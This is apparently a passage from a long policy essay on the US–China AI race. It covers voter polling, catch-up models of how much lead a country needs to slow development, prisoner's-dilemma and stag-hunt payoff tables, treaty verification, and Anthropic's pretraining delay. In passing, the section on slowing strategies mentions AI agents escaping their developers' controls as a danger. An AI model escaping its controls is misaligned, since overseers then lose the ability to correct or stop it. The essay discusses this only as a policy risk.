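The question in the second row is also loaded. It presents caution as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, which few people would reject, and omits the possible downsides of caution.

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a more direct test. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. When the company surveyed 2,299 voters in March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

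### Why the answers do not contradict each other

People who want America to lead and also want stricter rules have two goals, and a separate question about each goal counts everyone who holds it. A forced choice counts only the goal that each person ranks higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters fall into four groups:

| Group | Share of voters | Wants to lead | Wants safety rules | Forced choice |
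|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants both, rules more | 40 | Yes | Yes | Rules |
| Wants both, the lead more | 20 | Yes | Yes | Lead |
| Wants only rules | 25 | No | Yes | Rules |
| Wants only the lead | 15 | Yes | No | Lead |

Three accurate polls of these voters could find that 75 percent want America to lead, 85 percent want safety rules, and 65 percent would choose rules over the lead, without anyone changing their mind between polls. Campaigners on either side could cite whichever figure helped them most.

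Real polls show the same overlap. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, so at least a quarter must consider both highly important.

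A week earlier, a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), found a sharper version of the same pattern. Most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted to slow its development down. These views are compatible because a country can slow down and still move faster than its rival. Someone could hold both by hoping that China would slow down too, or that America's lead is large enough to give some of it up. The poll does not show how many people had thought about this.

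Forced-choice questions have their own weakness, because people may not accept the premise. A voter who doubts that safety rules would give China the lead can choose the rules without expecting to lose anything. The Change Research result therefore probably overstates how many voters would accept Chinese leadership in exchange for safety. It is better evidence that a warning about China does not by itself persuade most voters to give up rules.

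A poll's sponsor affects which questions people are asked. The AI Policy Institute wants stricter rules, as does the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens. The campaign commissioned a survey reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). Gallup's result carries more weight because its partner's main interest is American competitiveness. Pew and AP-NORC have no obvious stake in the answer, but neither asked people to choose between safety and leading in AI.

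### Public answers and official language

Politicians often present regulating AI and leading in AI as alternatives. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", and a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". Democrats have used similar language. When Chuck Schumer launched a plan for AI legislation in June 2023, he called innovation the "north star" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead.

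RAND concluded that the public and the White House were "in sync", at least for now, while Swartz concluded that voters reject the argument politicians are making. Both can be right because they measured different things. RAND's survey shows that the public broadly shares the government's goal of leading, but RAND did not ask whether people accept looser rules as the way to achieve it.

Voters and officials clearly differ on the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Only 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, and support is highest among Republicans, at 20 percent, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. The poll's sponsor has an interest in that result, but the Senate's rejection of the ban suggests that many legislators also believed few of their voters supported it.

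The public is more divided about working with other countries. *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (Fox News, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. Racing alone therefore has more public support than racing without rules.

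None of this evidence can show whether the race framing changes what officials do. Zhang and Dafoe's participants read a short passage once, whereas people in Washington have heard the argument for years from lobbyists, colleagues and intelligence agencies. Officials also have more to lose than survey participants if they seem weak on China. An experiment on legislators or their staff would be better evidence, but none appears to exist. For now, the case that the framing influences policy depends on lobbying records and officials' accounts, such as those collected by Transformer.

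Polls suggest that voters give officials considerable freedom on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 percent trusted Democrats more on the issue, while 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither party. Voters who reject the race argument have no obvious party to vote for, so officials can keep using it without losing much support.

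## Would a country lose its lead by slowing down?

The United States would probably keep its lead if it slowed down moderately, because Chinese developers rely partly on American advances and would slow down too. If it stopped completely, it would probably lose the lead within a year. How much it could slow down without losing the lead depends on how fast Chinese developers could go on their own, which nobody has measured.

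### Amodei's limit and Qian's question

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support preparing now for a possible slowdown through policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

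Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September and proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with China. According to The Indian Express, Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent making AI systems reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

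Amodei wrote that pacing by democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than that lead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first, with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation and theft.

Qian, who quotes this passage, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks their policies imply "the larger, the better", and attributes this more to anxiety than to measurement. People see China's engineers or its electricity supply and conclude that it is about to surge ahead, but neither could change who leads during a slowdown. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

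Qian is right that no lead can be called sufficient unless someone says what it has to be sufficient for. But an analyst who specifies how long the slowdown should last and how the follower would respond can estimate how large a lead a country needs.

### What happens to the gap when the leader slows

Amodei's limit assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader. A country with a six-month lead could then stop for six months, or go at half speed for a year, before the follower caught up. The catch-up equation gives a different result because the follower slows down as the gap closes. Part of its speed comes from copying the leader, and a smaller gap leaves less to copy.

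In the same illustrative example as before, the leader advances at g = 1 a year, the follower would advance at f = 0.4 on its own, and the strength of copying is c = 1.2. The gap x is 0.5 and the lag is six months.

If the leader drops to half speed, the gap x changes at a rate of 0.5 − 0.4 − 1.2x, so it shrinks towards 0.1 / 1.2, or about 0.08. The slower leader takes two months to cover that distance, so it ends up with a two-month lead. The follower never overtakes as long as the leader's speed stays above 0.4, the rate the follower can manage alone.

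If the leader stops completely, the gap x changes at a rate of −0.4 − 1.2x. The follower initially keeps advancing at a speed of 1, of which copying provides 0.6. Copying adds less as the gap shrinks, so the follower's speed falls to 0.4 by the time it draws level. This takes ln(2.5) / 1.2 years, or about nine months.

A temporary stop hurts the leader less than it seems to. After six months the leader would still be ahead by 0.12, and if it then returned to its old speed, the gap would grow back to 0.39 within a year. This matters for the strategy in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown and, if that fails, resume as slowly as it can without losing to China.

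But other kinds of follower would also be six months behind. A follower with f = 0.7 and c = 0.6 innovates more and copies less, but its lag is also (1 − 0.7) / 0.6 = 0.5 years. The last column of the table shows a follower that keeps its speed whatever the leader does, which is the assumption behind Amodei's limit.

| Leader's speed | Mostly copies (f = 0.4, c = 1.2) | Mostly innovates (f = 0.7, c = 0.6) | Does not depend on the leader (f = 1, c = 0) |
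|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Stays 6 months behind | Stays 6 months behind | Stays 6 months behind |
| Half | Never overtakes | Overtakes after 18 months | Overtakes after 12 months |
| Stopped | Overtakes after 9 months | Overtakes after 7 months | Overtakes after 6 months |

The leader can safely stop for as long as the follower's lag if the follower does not copy at all, and for about one and a half times as long if it mostly copies. Amodei's limit is therefore the most cautious case, provided the follower does not speed up on its own.

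This also gives a rough answer to Qian's question. To stop for one year, a country would need a lead of about 12 months on the cautious assumption, or about 8 months if the follower mostly copies and the lead grew because copying became harder. A two-year stop would need a lead of about 24 or 16 months. Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028 would thus cover Amodei's "year or two", but the current lead of about six months would not. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which no realistic lead could cover, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Much of the disagreement about the size of the lead comes from disagreement about how long the safety work will take.

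### How dependent are Chinese developers?

A ChinaTalk article is the best attempt to apply this to the real world. It estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it did not follow the United States, which suggests that China depends considerably on US progress. The article examines two ways of slowing down.

One way to slow down is to limit companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. If each doubling of compute adds a little over three months of lead, as the estimates of the American advantage imply, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about three months.

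The other option is to keep building models at full speed but test them for longer before release. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap might stay the same or widen. This is not pacing, because the companies' internal models would improve as fast as before. It would not help with dangers that arise inside the companies, such as AI agents escaping their controls.

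mtslive, in *America First*, points out a tension in the case against slowing down alone. Some of the people who fear that China would overtake a slower America also say that Chinese models have progressed by cribbing from American ones. If they are right about the cribbing, slowing American models might slow everyone, without a treaty. In the equation this works only down to the follower's own speed. Below that, the follower takes the lead and sets the pace itself.

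Most proposed safety rules would not come near that point. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety campaigners' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. Even a 2 percent cut in the leader's speed would shorten the lag in the worked example by less than three days. The article adds that most people who want a complete pause want China to pause too.

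### What would reverse the result

Theft is the most obvious danger. A thief who takes a finished model closes the whole gap at once, so if China stole the best American model on the first day of a full stop, it could take the lead immediately. If the United States had instead slowed to half speed, it would have to rebuild its lead from nothing after the theft, and in the worked example that lead would never exceed 0.08. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level stops a determined attack by a powerful state. They do not think a few months of quick fixes could get companies to that level. A country that intends to slow down therefore needs better security first, or it may lose its lead before it can use it.

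The follower could also speed up on its own. If f rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the leader dropped to half speed, the follower would overtake it after about 19 months instead of never. China's own chips might improve faster than expected, its AI systems might automate more of its research, or Beijing might treat a rival's slowdown as an opportunity and invest heavily. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better algorithms faster than developers with more. That makes a sudden acceleration less likely but still possible.

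Finally, the equation assumes that having a lead does not help a country progress faster. If AI research becomes self-accelerating, a leader that slows down gives up future growth as well as some of its current lead, and a follower that keeps going could be the first to accelerate. This possibility is also the main reason people want to slow down, so the calculation is least reliable when the case for slowing down is strongest.

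### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Whether a follower speeds up depends partly on what it expects the leader to do. Game theorists describe such choices with payoff tables. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is side A's payoff and the second is side B's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact values mean little.

They represent the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma:

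| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this ranking is wrong and change three of the payoffs. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, because the two sides could then cooperate on reducing the risks. The result is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together,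 while either can catch a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does best by doing whatever the other does. If A expects B to hold back with probability p, A's average payoff is 5p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p is above one third. If the payoff for mutual restraint were 3.5 instead of 5, holding back would be better only when p was above two thirds.

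The conclusion depends heavily on that payoff. With only the first two changes, racing is as good as holding back when the other side holds back and better when it doesn't, so there is never a reason to prefer restraint. The game becomes a stag hunt only if cooperation works well enough to make mutual restraint clearly better than winning alone. Someone who thinks China would cheat on any agreement will not accept a payoff of 5 for mutual restraint.

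A defender of racing can also argue that restraint is pointless if China will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race when its rival is certain to, but they consider such certainty unrealistic. They argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, and that a country that holds back can use diplomacy or deterrence to discourage its rival from racing. They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that an all-out race could end in something worse than a rival's victory, such as human extinction. In that case, it would be better to hold back even if the rival raced.

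Both tables treat the two sides as equals, but the United States and China are not equal. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, describes a model that includes the gap between them. The model comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its outcome depends on the size of that gap, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how likely it is that the prize exists at all. In some conditions both sides pause, and in others both race. Both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the outcome called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up.

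The column argues that Amodei's proposal assumes Subversion and tries to prevent it with chip controls, although in the model the sprint ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Chip controls lengthen the time a sprint would take, and evidence of danger reduces the follower's reason to sprint, so a government that wanted to pace could use both. But the column fairly criticizes the balance, since Amodei devoted three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about AI incidents.

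### Fear, secrecy and cut corners

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind. AI is likely to create one because nobody can count it the way they count missiles, and tests of its ability are imprecise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explore the consequences with the international relations scholar Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The three risks are losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI.

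They are unsure the war would happen, because it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless, and many officials still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, adds to the danger.

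Slowing down does not remove the dilemma if the leader also tries to widen its lead. To Beijing, Amodei's plan can look like a request that China accept permanent second place. The state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of how racing affects safety. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Hostility, e, runs from 0, for teams that do not mind who builds a safe AI, to 1, for teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as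 a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's precautions exceed Δ/e, where e is the hostility between the teams, the follower will find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and win. The leader therefore takes precautions of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum hostility, the chance of a safe outcome is 20 percent. If hostility falls to 0.4, the chance rises to 50 percent, and at 0.2 the leader can take every precaution.

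This supports Amodei's view that a lead gives the leader time for safety work, but reducing hostility works equally well. A policy that doubled both the lead and the hostility would leave the leader taking the same risks. In the model, teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Governments that share information about how advanced their systems are may therefore need to agree on limits at the same time.

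Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case for a lead, writing that a country could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and his co-authors object that this would work only if the United States reached superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack and its government then wanted to use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so.

Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down would not help much, because safety researchers need more capable systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that they need these systems, but point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a new one replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability. Some preparations, such as passing laws and negotiating agreements, do not get much faster when AI development speeds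 up.

### Can either side check the other?

Sceptics think an agreement to slow down would fail because nobody could enforce it. A column in The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Amodei wants a "speed limit" on self-improvement modelled on the missile treaties, and the column objects that nobody has built a way to measure that speed.

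The objection is strong against limits on the speed of research but weaker against limits on compute, because frontier training still needs very large data centres that satellites can see. But the upper end of Epoch AI's satellite-based estimate for the Horinger site was almost four times the lower end, and that range is too wide to enforce a precise limit. Inspectors on the ground could do better, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that they might learn commercial or military secrets. They also say there are few concrete proposals for punishing cheating beyond economic sanctions. As algorithms improve, developers may eventually be able to build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, so any limit on compute would probably work only for a time.

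Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a way to restrain rivals that relies less on trust. Under their scheme, called mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first with covert action and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time, but if AI companies became very good at stopping hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a mistaken belief about what a rival was training could start a war.

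Political will is also scarce. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with elaborate measures against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" within days of Amodei's first essay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rivals cooperated during the Cold War. They did, but the sceptics' point about the test ban applies to that cooperation too, because the superpowers agreed most easily on what they could see.

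### The record so far

Anthropic provides the main example of deliberate pacing. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company used the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

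The delay probably does little to slow AI as a whole. Lifland's group calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues, as does its American rivals' research. One company's pause therefore weakens that company's position somewhat but hardly affects the most advanced American AI or China's distance from it.

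Waiting periods look more effective. Anthropic has agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The forecasts below are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume that a waiting period applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, and that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

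| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Even the longer rule would cause a delay shorter than the current American lead. The United States could probably adopt it alone without China overtaking it, but the rule would provide far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

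Anthropic's account is open to doubt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. The announcement came 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Still, the blogger believes the schedule did slip, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei has also said that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is one of the few reported cases of a developer losing some of its lead through caution, though the rivals that gained were mostly American.

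Mowshowitz makes a different criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic stays at the frontier so that its safety practices will influence competitors, but staying there also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, which could speed up the development Anthropic wants to pace.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow its development. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent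 said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released afterwards.

Amodei's plan for coordination with China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, and the talks have not publicly produced a binding commitment at any level. A channel for reporting incidents is still useful, because it gives each side evidence of dangers that might make it less eager to race. The United States could also share methods for keeping AI under control without waiting for a treaty. During the Cold War, it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want the Soviets to lose control of theirs.
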